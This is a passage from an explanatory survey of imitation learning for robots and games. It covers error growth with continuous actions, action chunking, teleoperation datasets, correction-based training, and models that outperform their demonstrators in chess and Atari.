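In the text experiment, a small language model had to complete a string of brackets so that each one closed in the right order. This time the gap widened with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder as the string gets longer. As evidence, they note that the expert network's weights were larger for longer strings, a rough sign that there was more to learn. If they are right, the guarantee is most useful for tasks that get longer without getting harder.

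### When actions are continuous

An imitator can exactly match a BeamRider player's choice among nine actions, but an imitator controlling a robot's joint has to match a real number and will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that these errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look harmless.

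The systems are *stable*, meaning that the effect of a push dies away exponentially, both with no control input and under the expert's control. The expert is smooth and deterministic. Yet for any method that learns a smooth, deterministic policy from recordings alone, there is such a system in which the execution error over $H$ steps is at least on the order of $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the expert's own states, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. Adding the same random noise to the policy's actions in every state does not help, and neither does knowing the reward.

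The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner cannot tell apart. Each has two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$. With one choice of the constants, the next values are:

$$\text{System A:}\quad p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = -0.6p + 0.2q + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = 0.2q + v$$

With both controls at zero, both systems settle down, though system A does so only because $p$ and $q$ act on each other. The expert for A uses $u = -1.4p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0.6p$, while the expert for B uses $u = 0.9p - 0.6q$ and $v = 0$. But the demonstrations start with $p = 0$, and both experts keep it there. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, with $u = -0.6q$, $v = 0$, and $q$ shrinking to a fifth of its value at each step.

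Now suppose the learner makes a small mistake and $p$ is no longer zero. Near zero, any smooth response to $p$ is close to a multiple of it, $ap$. Together with the copied $-0.6q$, this gives

$$p' = (1.4 + a)\,p \ \text{ in A}, \qquad p' = (-0.9 + a)\,p \ \text{ in B}.$$

The mistake shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That interval has width 2, but the two systems' multipliers always differ by 2.3, so no value of $a$ works for both. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15, and the mistake grows 16-fold in 20 steps and more than a thousandfold in 50. Leaving the controls alone would have been safe in both systems, but copying the expert's response to $q$ cancels the interaction that kept A stable.

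The full proof adds a region where the expert's behavior is too intricate to learn exactly, which causes the first small mistake. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, ordinary cloning got better at predicting the expert on held-out data as training went on, but its errors in execution got worse. Random actions strayed further at first but ended up closer to the expert's path than any of the learned policies. The researchers designed the system to be difficult, so the simulation confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it affects real robots.

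One way to avoid this error growth is to use a richer policy. In a simpler case with one coordinate, $x' = \pm 1.5x + u$, the learner does not know the sign. A policy that alternates between $u = -1.5x$ and $u = 1.5x$ brings $x$ to zero within two steps, since one of the two must be right. Choosing between them at random succeeds half the time at each step. A policy with memory can work out the sign from the previous step. Each of these policies breaks a condition of the theorem, because they use the time, state-dependent randomness and the past, respectively.

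Common robotics techniques may benefit from the same loophole. In the simulation, a *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers, strayed less than ordinary cloning. People usually use diffusion policies because demonstrators do the same task in several different ways, but this one helped even though the expert had only one way.

Better data can also keep small errors from growing exponentially. A few demonstrations that started with $p$ away from zero would distinguish A from B. More generally, Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough around its usual path. Without such data, exponential growth can be unavoidable when the system is unstable if left alone. In high-dimensional examples they constructed, every policy's errors grow like $2^H$ up to a ceiling,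 however complex the policy.

These findings are consistent with the horizon-free result, which depends on the learner matching the expert's actions *exactly* in most runs. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a curve of limited steepness from $n$ exact samples. The typical error can be as small as $1/n$, but the chance of predicting a new value exactly may still be zero. So in a continuous task, nearly every run contains a disagreement, $\rho$ is close to 1, and the bound $R\rho$ is almost uninformative. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself grow exponentially.

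The horizon-free guarantee therefore suits text and button presses better than motor commands. With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially, but they do not always do so. Walker2d's joint commands are continuous, and the learner's performance did not deteriorate over 500 steps.

### Acting without looking

In *action chunking*, a policy predicts several future actions from one observation and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Most large robot policies now work this way. In systems A and B, mistakes grew because of the learner's attempts to correct them, so a robot's inability to correct mistakes between observations may be less risky than it sounds.

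Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent this growth. Their guarantee applies if the system is stable when left alone and the planned actions would also be stable in some system, even an incorrect model of the real one. If the chunks are long enough, the learner's total squared deviation from the expert's path is at most a constant times its squared error on the expert's states, however long the task.

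While the robot carries out a chunk, it does not react to its own deviations, so the system's stability has time to shrink them. If a deviation loses a fifth of its size at every step, 11% of it remains after ten steps. The necessary chunk length depends only on the logarithm of the system's constants, so chunks can be fairly short. However, the robot must carry out the whole chunk, because predicting ten actions and using only the first brings the original problem back.

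Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool Hang, a difficult simulated robot-arm task, and found that executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate. The policy specifies where the hand should go, and a fast low-level controller moves it there, which makes the system stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, has no such controller, and chunking made performance much worse.

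For unstable systems, they recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out, while recording the actions the expert intended. The expert then has to recover from small disturbances, so the data include the kind of examples that Pomerleau created with shifted images. With an equal mix of disturbed and undisturbed runs, the guaranteed bound on the error grows only linearly with the horizon if the system is smooth.

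On HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as DAgger, without requiring the expert to label the learner's own runs. Recording the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones was catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable for robots doing very delicate work.

The experts in these experiments were neural networks that responded only to the current state. Human demonstrators behave less simply, and chunking may help with them for other reasons. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) investigated these reasons in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* using a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. Unlike chunking, this policy neither commits to a sequence of actions nor reduces the number of decisions.

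On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot-arm tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, an ordinary policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, a chunking policy 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. So on these tasks, the improvement required neither planning a sequence nor making fewer decisions.

Pauses in the demonstrations partly explain this. In a drawer-opening task, the demonstrators stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. A policy that sees only the current image gets nearly the same input throughout the pause, so it learns to wait or pull with some probability of each. Given an older image, it can tell how long ago the hand arrived. Across Libero-90, the best predictor of a person's action was the observation from ten steps, or half a second, earlier.

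Pauses can't be the whole explanation, because chunking also helped on several tasks where a delay hardly improved predictions of human actions. Lazzati and colleagues point out that an older observation also predates the learner's latest mistakes, so it is more likely to resemble the demonstrations. For smooth, deterministic systems, they prove that a delay of $k$ steps and chunks of length $k$ each reduce the worst-case growth from $2^H$ to about $(k+1)^{H/k}$. For $H = 100$ and $k = 10$, that is a drop from about $10^{30}$ to 26 billion, though neither number is a realistic forecast.

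On Robomimic, a second set of simulated arm tasks that includes Tool Hang, a fixed delay was not enough. Lazzati and colleagues suspected that chunking also works like an *ensemble*, a group of predictors whose combined output is more reliable than that of a single one. A chunking policy learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the previous one, from the one before that, and so on. To use all these predictions without carrying out chunks, they took a trained chunking policy and picked a delay at random at every step. They also trained several separate chunking networks and combined them. These are the success rates, with the best chunk length or delay for each method:

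| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunking | Fixed delay | Random delay | Several chunking networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

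Random delays closed most of the gap between a fixed delay and chunking. The same was true in tests on a real robot arm, which covered three tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, with 50 trials per method and task. The gains from using several networks support the ensemble explanation, though averaging independently trained networks often helps anyway.

These results limit how far the stability argument can explain chunking in practice. A policy with random delays reconsiders its action at every step instead of running a whole chunk without feedback, yet it did nearly as well as chunking, but only when the robot chose 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies did worse than chunking, and performance improved when the policy carried out actions in groups of five. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people update their movements only about two to ten times a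 second, so consecutive actions at the higher rate belong together.

### When the learner is too small to copy the expert

The horizon-free result leaves little reason to keep an expert available if the learner can represent the expert's policy. But a small network copying a large one often can't represent that policy. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found that asking the expert is especially useful in such cases, provided that the learner can represent the expert's *value function*. This function, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert finish the task.

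A value function can be much simpler than a policy. For example, a robot might pass a pillar on the left or the right depending on the wallpaper pattern, although both routes are equally good. A learner has to recognize the pattern to copy the robot's policy, but the value function only has to give both routes the same score.

Let $a^E_h$ be the action that the expert would take at step $h$ and $a_h$ the one that the learner takes. A standard identity then gives the learner's total shortfall:

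$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \text{learner}}\left[\,Q(s_h, a^E_h) - Q(s_h, a_h)\,\right].$$

The average is over states that the *learner* reaches, and recordings of the expert may not include them. The learner doesn't know $Q$ either, because it never sees a reward. The algorithm that Viano and colleagues propose, called OVI, deals with this by considering a whole set of candidate value functions. It works through the task one step at a time:

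1. The learner performs the task up to step $h$ many times, and the expert labels the states reached, as in DAgger.
2. The program finds the candidate value function that makes the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
3. The learner shifts probability toward the actions that this candidate rates highly, and the program repeats the search.

After enough rounds, the expert has almost no advantage left under any candidate value function. If the true value function is one of the candidates, the expert has almost no real advantage either.

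The number of questions OVI needs depends on the size of this set, not on the complexity of the expert's policy. However, its guaranteed bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon, which is far worse than the bound for cloning a policy that the learner can represent.

Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough for this approach. Viano and colleagues constructed tasks with two steps and two candidate value functions in which any method that cannot query the expert needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states. Knowing the reward function is also not enough, even if the learner can query the expert, because the reward indicates which states are good but not which actions lead to them.

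To test the idea, they trained learners of different sizes on four simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64. Methods that used recordings received ten expert trajectories, while interactive methods had ten rounds of questions. They repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds.

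Behavior cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer but got worse as the networks shrank, while OVI still performed well with only two neurons per layer. DAgger's decline shows that asking the expert was not enough by itself, since DAgger tries to copy actions that a small network cannot represent. SPOIL, which uses value functions but learns only from recorded data, also generally deteriorated faster than OVI. The tasks are small, and the guarantee does not cover the simplified version of OVI tested, which learns one policy for all steps.

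Viano and colleagues also built an artificial task with a huge number of equally good policies, any of which the expert might follow. DAgger's behavior gradually became more like the expert's, but its reward was slow to reach the expert's level. OVI matched the expert's reward much sooner, though its behavior stayed as different from the expert's as it was at the start.

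## Robot arms taught by remote control

Action chunking came into robotics partly through ALOHA, a two-armed robot that a team from Stanford, Berkeley and Meta built to make demonstrations cheap. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced the robot and a policy called ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers). Lazzati and colleagues count ACT among the first robot policies to use chunking in its present form.

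### ALOHA and ACT

ALOHA has two pairs of arms. The operator moves two small *leader* arms by hand, and two larger *follower* arms copy the angle of every joint. The leaders' weight helps by slowing the operator's hands and damping small tremors. A leader costs about $3,300 and a follower about $5,600, and the whole system, including four webcams and a frame, costs less than $20,000. Zhao and colleagues put the price of a commercial system with two humanlike hands at $400,000 or more. ALOHA has only two-fingered grippers, but its operators managed 14 of the 15 tasks in the commercial system's demonstration videos.

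Fifty times a second, the computer records the four camera images and the followers' joint angles as the observation, and the leaders' joint angles as the action. The two sets of angles differ when the robot touches something. If the follower's fingers close on a battery, they stop, but the operator keeps squeezing and the leader's fingers close further. The motors push harder the further a follower lags behind its leader, so the strength of the grip depends on this lag, which the followers' angles alone would not show.

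ACT turns one observation into a chunk of future target angles for both arms. In simulation, it succeeded 1% of the time when it predicted one action at a time and 44% with chunks of 100 actions, or two seconds of movement at ALOHA's rate. ACT can also make a new prediction at every step and average all its predictions for the current moment. This makes the motion smoother, and it raised the success rate by about three percentage points.

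For the tests on the real robot, one person recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, or 100 for the cable tie. A demonstration lasted 8 to 14 seconds, so each task had only 10 to 20 minutes of data. Collecting it took 30 to 60 minutes, since somebody had to put the objects back each time and the operator made mistakes. Training took another five hours on one graphics card. These are the success rates over 25 attempts per task:

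| Task | Success |
|---|---|
| Push a battery into a remote control | 96% |
| Put a shoe on a dummy foot and fasten it | 92% |
| Open a ziploc bag | 88% |
| Open the lid of a small condiment cup | 84% |
| Cut a piece of tape and hang it on a box | 64% |
| Thread a velcro cable tie through its loop | 20% |

The best earlier method in the comparison completed none of the six tasks. ALOHA's follower arms are accurate only to within 5 to 8 millimeters, so ACT had to correct its aim by sight. It therefore had trouble with the cable tie, which was thin, black and hard to see against a black tabletop. The robot picked up the tie in 92% of attempts, caught the other end in 40% and threaded it in 20%.

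The objects always started somewhere along the same 15-centimeter line, on the same table. An hour of an operator's time was therefore enough to teach ACT a skill that worked in one place, but we can't tell from these results how it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### The price of a large collection

In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google (2022) tried to cover many tasks and several rooms. Over 17 months, they used 13 robots to collect about 130,000 demonstrations (roughly 20 per robot per day), mostly of picking up, moving and putting away objects in office kitchens. The policy they trained could follow over 700 written instructions, such as "place water bottle upright". It succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training data and 76% of the time on 21 new ones, which combined familiar actions and objects in new ways.

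Datasets have since grown to thousands of hours. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) released ABC-130K, which they describe as the largest open teleoperation dataset. It contains 3,553 hours of two-armed work in 134,806 recordings, which average a minute and a half. The 195 tasks include folding paper planes and taking credit cards out of wallets. They compare it with AgiBot-World, which has 3,000 hours recorded on a $30,000 robot, and MolmoAct2, which has 720 hours. They also had 7,000 hours of their own data for development.

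Collecting such a dataset takes longer than the recordings last. With ALOHA, an hour of data took about three hours to collect. At that rate, ABC-130K would have taken about 10,700 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person. A professional operation probably loses less time to resets and mistakes, but every extra hour of data still requires a robot and an operator.

One way to reduce this cost is to record demonstrations without a robot. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 532 hours by teleoperating robots with virtual-reality equipment. For about 1,000 more hours, more than 100 people folded clothes in over 200 homes, holding a camera-equipped mechanical gripper in each hand. Software calculates each gripper's path from the video, so these recordings still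 include actions. The participants handled 5,000 different garments on beds, tables and drying racks, at all hours of the day, which would be hard to arrange in a robot lab.

The robotics company Generalist reports the largest figures. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, with over 10,000 more added each week, as much as 250 people would produce by recording for 40 hours each. *GEN-1* reports more than half a million hours by April 2026. People wore cheap recording devices during ordinary activities, and the models learned from these recordings before training on any robot data. They then needed about an hour of robot data per task. Ordinary video of people is even cheaper, but it doesn't record the actions.

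### More demonstrations or more variety

More demonstrations of a single task can eventually stop helping. Xu and colleagues trained their policy, XR-2, on different amounts of teleoperated clothes-folding data. It succeeded 34% of the time with 30 hours of data, 84% with 120 hours and 82% with 160 hours. They attribute the remaining failures to distribution shift, which more expert demonstrations would not fix. The object-flipping policies described earlier stopped improving at a much lower level of performance.

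Generalist found no such limit when it varied the amount of general data that a model saw *before* learning a task. The error in predicting the next action followed a power law,

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $D$ is the number of recordings in the general data, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each group of tasks. Under such a law, every doubling of the data reduces the error by the same percentage. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for instance, a doubling would reduce it by 7%, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. The model also has to be large enough. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six or seven billion kept improving.

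A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee a better robot, as the driving experiments with extra inputs showed. Allshire and colleagues found that those of their robot policies that succeeded more often tended to have lower error in predicted actions on held-out recordings. But the usual validation loss, which is the training objective computed on held-out recordings, had no significant relation to success, and for one policy it got worse while the robot got better. Generalist ran blind tests on real robots, in which more general data led to higher success rates.

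Even with a large dataset, a policy's performance depends heavily on the design of the network. Allshire and colleagues trained three versions of a policy on the same 7,000 hours of data, changing only how the part that processes images and text passes information to the part that generates actions. The average success rates on three tasks were 0%, 4% and 33%. On one of the tasks, turning mugs right side up, no version succeeded more than 2% of the time.

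To separate the amount of data from its variety, Brohan and colleagues retrained RT-1 on reduced versions of its dataset. They shrank it by limiting the number of demonstrations per instruction, or narrowed it by dropping the quarter of the instructions that had the fewest demonstrations. The last column in this table combines tests with new instructions, distracting objects and unfamiliar backgrounds:

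| Demonstrations kept | Instructions kept | Success on familiar instructions | Success under new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| 51% | 100% | 71% | 50% |
| 37% | 100% | 55% | 46% |
| 22% | 100% | 59% | 29% |
| 97% | 75% | 86% | 54% |

Dropping a quarter of the instructions removed only 3% of the demonstrations, yet it hurt performance under new conditions almost as much as dropping half of the demonstrations did. Brohan and colleagues conclude that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. On familiar instructions, though, halving the demonstrations did more harm than dropping a quarter of the instructions.

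The comparison also somewhat favors variety. Limiting the demonstrations per instruction removes recordings only where there are many similar ones, so the half that was removed was probably less useful than the half that was kept. The tests under new conditions covered only 73 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

Some of the variety in training data can come from another robot. When Brohan and colleagues added 209,000 successful grasps by a different type of arm, RT-1's success rate at picking objects out of a bin rose from 22% to 39%. Training on the other arm's data alone gave a success rate of 0%.

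Generalist also reports that quality and diversity matter more than volume. It compared eight sets of general data that differed in who collected them and how much freedom the collectors had, from prescribed tasks to doing anything they liked. After further training on specific tasks, the prediction error was 4–5% higher with the worst set than with the best. The source of the data therefore matters, but the comparison did not vary the volume, so it does not show which matters more.

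### What makes a demonstration good

A person's demonstrations of the same task vary. In one of the ALOHA tasks, the robot passes a piece of tape from one gripper to the other in midair, and the handover happened in a different place in every demonstration, even though one operator recorded them all. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of this variation in simulation, where they could also write a program to do the task. ACT learned to pass a cube between grippers with 86% success from 50 demonstrations by the program, and 50% success from the same number by a person. For inserting a peg into a socket, the rates were 32% and 20%.

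ACT handles such variation with a second network during training. This network compresses the actions the person took into a short list of numbers, $z$, which can describe how the person did the task on that occasion. The policy receives $z$ along with the joint angles and images, so it can reproduce an early or a late handover instead of averaging the two. On the robot there is no recording to compress, so $z$ is fixed at zero, which stands for a typical style. When Zhao and colleagues removed this part of ACT, average success fell from 35% to 2% with human demonstrations but hardly changed with the program's demonstrations.

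Making demonstrations as uniform as possible would worsen distribution shift. Research teams have made different choices about how much to standardize them. Xu and colleagues wrote a standard procedure for each part of a task, covering the arrangement of the objects, the robot's starting position and the order of work. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, divided the 100 demonstrations for each task among four operators so that the policy would not pick up one person's habits. Both projects checked their recordings by hand.

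Demonstrations can also be too slow. The operators in *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) moved ALOHA's arms slowly to be more precise. The trained robot was sometimes unstable. The researchers attributed this to tiny variations in the recorded joint angles, so they dropped every second frame. Pauses also cause problems for a policy that sees only the current image. Zhao and colleagues saw robots trained with earlier methods stop in certain positions and never move again.

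The simplest way to filter demonstrations is by length. *Assistive Tele-op* (2021) had more than 6,000 simulated demonstrations by volunteers and paid workers recruited online, but used 533 that took fewer than 900 steps because shorter demonstrations were better. This removes fumbling, but it also removes demonstrations in which the operator dropped something and calmly picked it up again, which contain the recoveries that a policy lacks. Allshire and colleagues kept an anonymous label for each operator in their dataset, which makes it possible to give a policy the operator's label as an input instead of discarding anyone's demonstrations.

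### When the controls hold the expert back

A skilled operator can still give poor demonstrations if the equipment is awkward. Zhao and colleagues asked six students to thread a zip tie and to separate two plastic cups with ALOHA. When the arms' update rate was cut from 50 times a second to five, the average time rose from 20 to 33 seconds for the zip tie and from 10 to 16 seconds for the cups. Generalist blames the slowness of most teleoperation on delays, a poor view and the lack of force feedback to the operator's hands.

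Behavior cloning copies the limits of the remote control along with the operator's skill. Li, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied an extreme case in which people used a game controller that moved the arm along only one axis at a time. A robot that copies them will move sideways, stop, move forward, stop and then move down, although it could reach the object in one diagonal movement.

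Their solution ignores the expert's actions and uses the demonstrations only to learn what progress looks like. A network $f$ learns to estimate how close a state is to the goal. For a state that the expert passed through $k$ steps before the end, its target is $\delta^k$, with $\delta = 0.95$ for the robot arm. So the final state has the value 1, a state ten steps earlier has 0.60, and one fifty steps earlier has 0.08. The learner then practices by reinforcement learning, with the increase in closeness as its reward:

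$$r_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t).$$

This reward depends only on the states, so the learner is free to use movements that the controller did not allow.

The difficulty is that a shortcut leads through states that the expert never visited. An earlier version of this method trained $f$ to give low values to all states from the learner's own practice, as a precaution against false optimism, and thereby discouraged shortcuts. Li and colleagues changed the way $f$ learns from practice:

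1. For each state that the learner reaches, the program runs the network several times with different random parts of it switched off. If the answers agree about as well as they do for the expert's states, the program trusts the estimate.
2. When an attempt passes through two trusted states, the program fills in the states between them as if progress had been steady. All other new states still get the value zero.
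3. The program retrains $f$ with these values, and the learner practices with the new reward.

Suppose the learner leaves the expert's route 30 steps from the goal, moves diagonally for ten steps and rejoins the route ten steps from the goal. The halfway point of the diagonal now counts as 20 steps from the goal, with a value of 0.36 instead of zero. Each diagonal step counts as two steps of progress. Because reinforcement learning usually gives earlier rewards more weight, the learner learns to take the diagonal.

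In a simple grid world, the expert could move only up, down, left and right, and needed 32 steps. With diagonal moves, the shortest route takes 24. The new method averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method tested took more than 32. In a maze where the expert had a tenth of the learner's acceleration, the expert needed 264 steps on average and the new method about 100. But the earlier version needed only 113, so most of the improvement came from practicing with a reward for progress, and only a little from filling in the gaps.

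For the test on a real arm, people used the game controller to record 550 demonstrations of picking up a cube in a simulator. The learner also practiced in the simulator before the researchers transferred its policy to the arm. Behavior cloning took 100 seconds to pick up the cube. The new method took 12 seconds according to the paper, or 11 according to the conference abstract. Li and colleagues describe it as ten times faster, rounding up from eight or nine.

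The task was easy because the cube started in one of three fixed places and the policy received its position directly instead of having to find it in an image. The method also needs a clearly reachable goal and a lot of practice. Training ran for up to ten million simulated steps, far more than anyone would want to run on a real arm.

### Practice and corrections after imitation

Even when nothing breaks, each practice attempt on a real robot takes time, equipment and often a person to supervise it, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI*. Zhao and colleagues add that labelling the learner's states, as in the original DAgger, can be slow and unnatural with teleoperation equipment.

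Robotics teams therefore let the operator take over. Xu and colleagues ran the same policy on several robots doing long household tasks. When a robot failed or was about to, an operator took control, fixed the problem or finished that part of the task, and handed control back. The robot carried on from there, so nobody had to reset the scene. The system saved each intervention as a new demonstration, already labelled with its part of the task.

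To keep the policy from forgetting what it could already do, they retrained it on equal numbers of corrections and original demonstrations. They also collected more corrections where the policy was weakest. With ten sub-tasks, the share for sub-task $i$, which has success rate $s_i$, was

$$w_i = 0.05 + 0.5\,\frac{1.05 - s_i}{\sum_j (1.05 - s_j)}.$$

Half of the corrections were spread evenly across the sub-tasks, and the other half went mainly to those that failed most often. A sub-task with a 58% success rate received about four times as much of this second half as one with a 93% success rate.

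The success rate for folding clothes rose from 58% to 74%, 82% and then 93% over three rounds of corrections. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that corrections keep helping after ordinary demonstrations have stopped doing so. However, they started from a weaker policy, trained on ten sub-tasks together, rather than the one that had levelled off at 84% with ordinary demonstrations. Only the third round took it past that level. A fairer test would have also trained a second policy on the same number of additional ordinary demonstrations.

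Small projects now use this technique as well. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) recorded 200 ordinary demonstrations for a toilet-cleaning robot, trained a policy on them, and then recorded 50 more runs in which the operator stepped in to correct the policy. The project used the free LeRobot software, which has this function built in. The 250 recordings total less than seven hours.

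Generalist's GEN-1, which combines these methods, succeeded 99% of the time on each of three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. Its predecessor, GEN-0, averaged 64% on the same tasks, and models trained from scratch, without the general data from people, averaged 19%. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0, and Generalist reports that it can work faster than the demonstrations it learned from.

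Generalist credits reinforcement learning from the robot's own experience for part of the speed. But GEN-1 also had more general data than GEN-0, a larger training budget, guidance from people and a new way of running the model, so it is unclear from the results how much each change contributed. The company says that some other tasks it tried have not reached 99%, and that the model's ability to improvise when something goes wrong can be a liability if the robot does something its user didn't want.

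## Game players that surpass their teachers

Games are better than robot tasks for testing whether a learner can surpass its demonstrator, because ratings and scores measure the skill of both. Learners have outperformed their teachers in chess, Atari games and Go, for three different reasons.

### Averaging out the errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained chess models by behavior cloning on games from the online server Lichess, capping the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models were small, with 50 million parameters, and predicted the text of a game one character at a time. They were never given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

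Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

The first two models surpassed theirs only at a low *temperature*, a setting $\tau$ that controls how a model turns probabilities into a choice. In the usual form, a move with learned probability $p_i$ gets played with probability

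$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}} .$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model plays each move as often as its teachers did. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always plays the most probable move. The ratings of about 1500 are for $\tau = 0.001$.

Zhang and colleagues proved that lowering the temperature is necessary in a simplified setting where each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have supplied the action in any situation. A perfect imitator then plays the average $\bar\pi$ of their policies $\pi_i$. If $R(\pi)$ is the expected reward for a choice, the imitator's reward is also an average, which can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it:

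$$R(\bar\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\pi_i).$$

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla face the same three positions. Ann always blunders in position 1, Ben in position 2 and Carla in position 3, but they otherwise find the best move, so each gets two out of three right. A model trained on their games gives the best move a probability of 2/3 in every position, so at $\tau = 1$ it also gets two out of three right on average. Lowering the temperature makes it play the best move more often, 80% of the time at $\tau = 0.5$ and 99.9% at $\tau = 0.1$. But if all three players make the same blunder in position 1, the model learns only that blunder there, and changing the temperature won't help.

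The players don't even have to be right most of the time. If two players each choose the best move 45% of the time, and otherwise one blunders with the queen and the other with a rook, then averaged over both, the best move has a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. A single player whose mistakes are random also works, since those mistakes differ from one game to the next.

In the chess experiment, the model capped at 1000 chose Stockfish's top move 23% of the time at temperature 1 and 30% of the time at temperature 0.001. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This pattern would be expected if the gain came from avoiding occasional blunders.

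Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of variety in its training data. In common positions, the moves were more alike than in the data with lower caps. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles an error-prone 1500, but that a 1500 does not resemble an error-prone 2000. This is plausible, but they could measure variety only in common positions, mainly openings and endgames. A small network that cannot play much above 1500 from text alone would also produce the same pattern. They stress that the effect removes errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

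### Inferring the aim from poor play

Averaging demonstrations helps little when they are all poor in the same way. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) proposed T-REX for this case in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, a network learns a reward function consistent with the ranking, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, which limits the learner to the demonstrator's level. T-REX instead looks for a reward that increases from the worse demonstrations to the better ones, without assuming that even the best is nearly optimal.

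Let $\hat R_i$ be the sum of the network's rewards over all the states in demonstration $i$. For every pair in which demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\hat R_j}}{e^{\hat R_i} + e^{\hat R_j}} .$$

If the network gives the better demonstration 5 and the worse one 3, the loss is 0.13. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, but a ranking rules it out because it gives a loss of 0.69 for every pair.

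For the Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues took 12 demonstrations per game from a reinforcement learner at various stages of training and ranked them by their true scores. Twelve demonstrations make only 66 pairs. For most games, the program therefore cut out 6,000 pairs of short clips and assumed that the clip from the better demonstration deserved the higher total. That clip never began earlier in the game than the other one, which encouraged the network to reward progress. The researchers also hid the score on the screen so that the network could not simply read it. These are the results:

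| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A form of behavior cloning given the same demonstrations scored below their average in every game. The demonstrations were weak, however. For comparison, an earlier project used a Seaquest demonstration that scored 101,120. The T-REX figures also come from the best of three training runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the true score.

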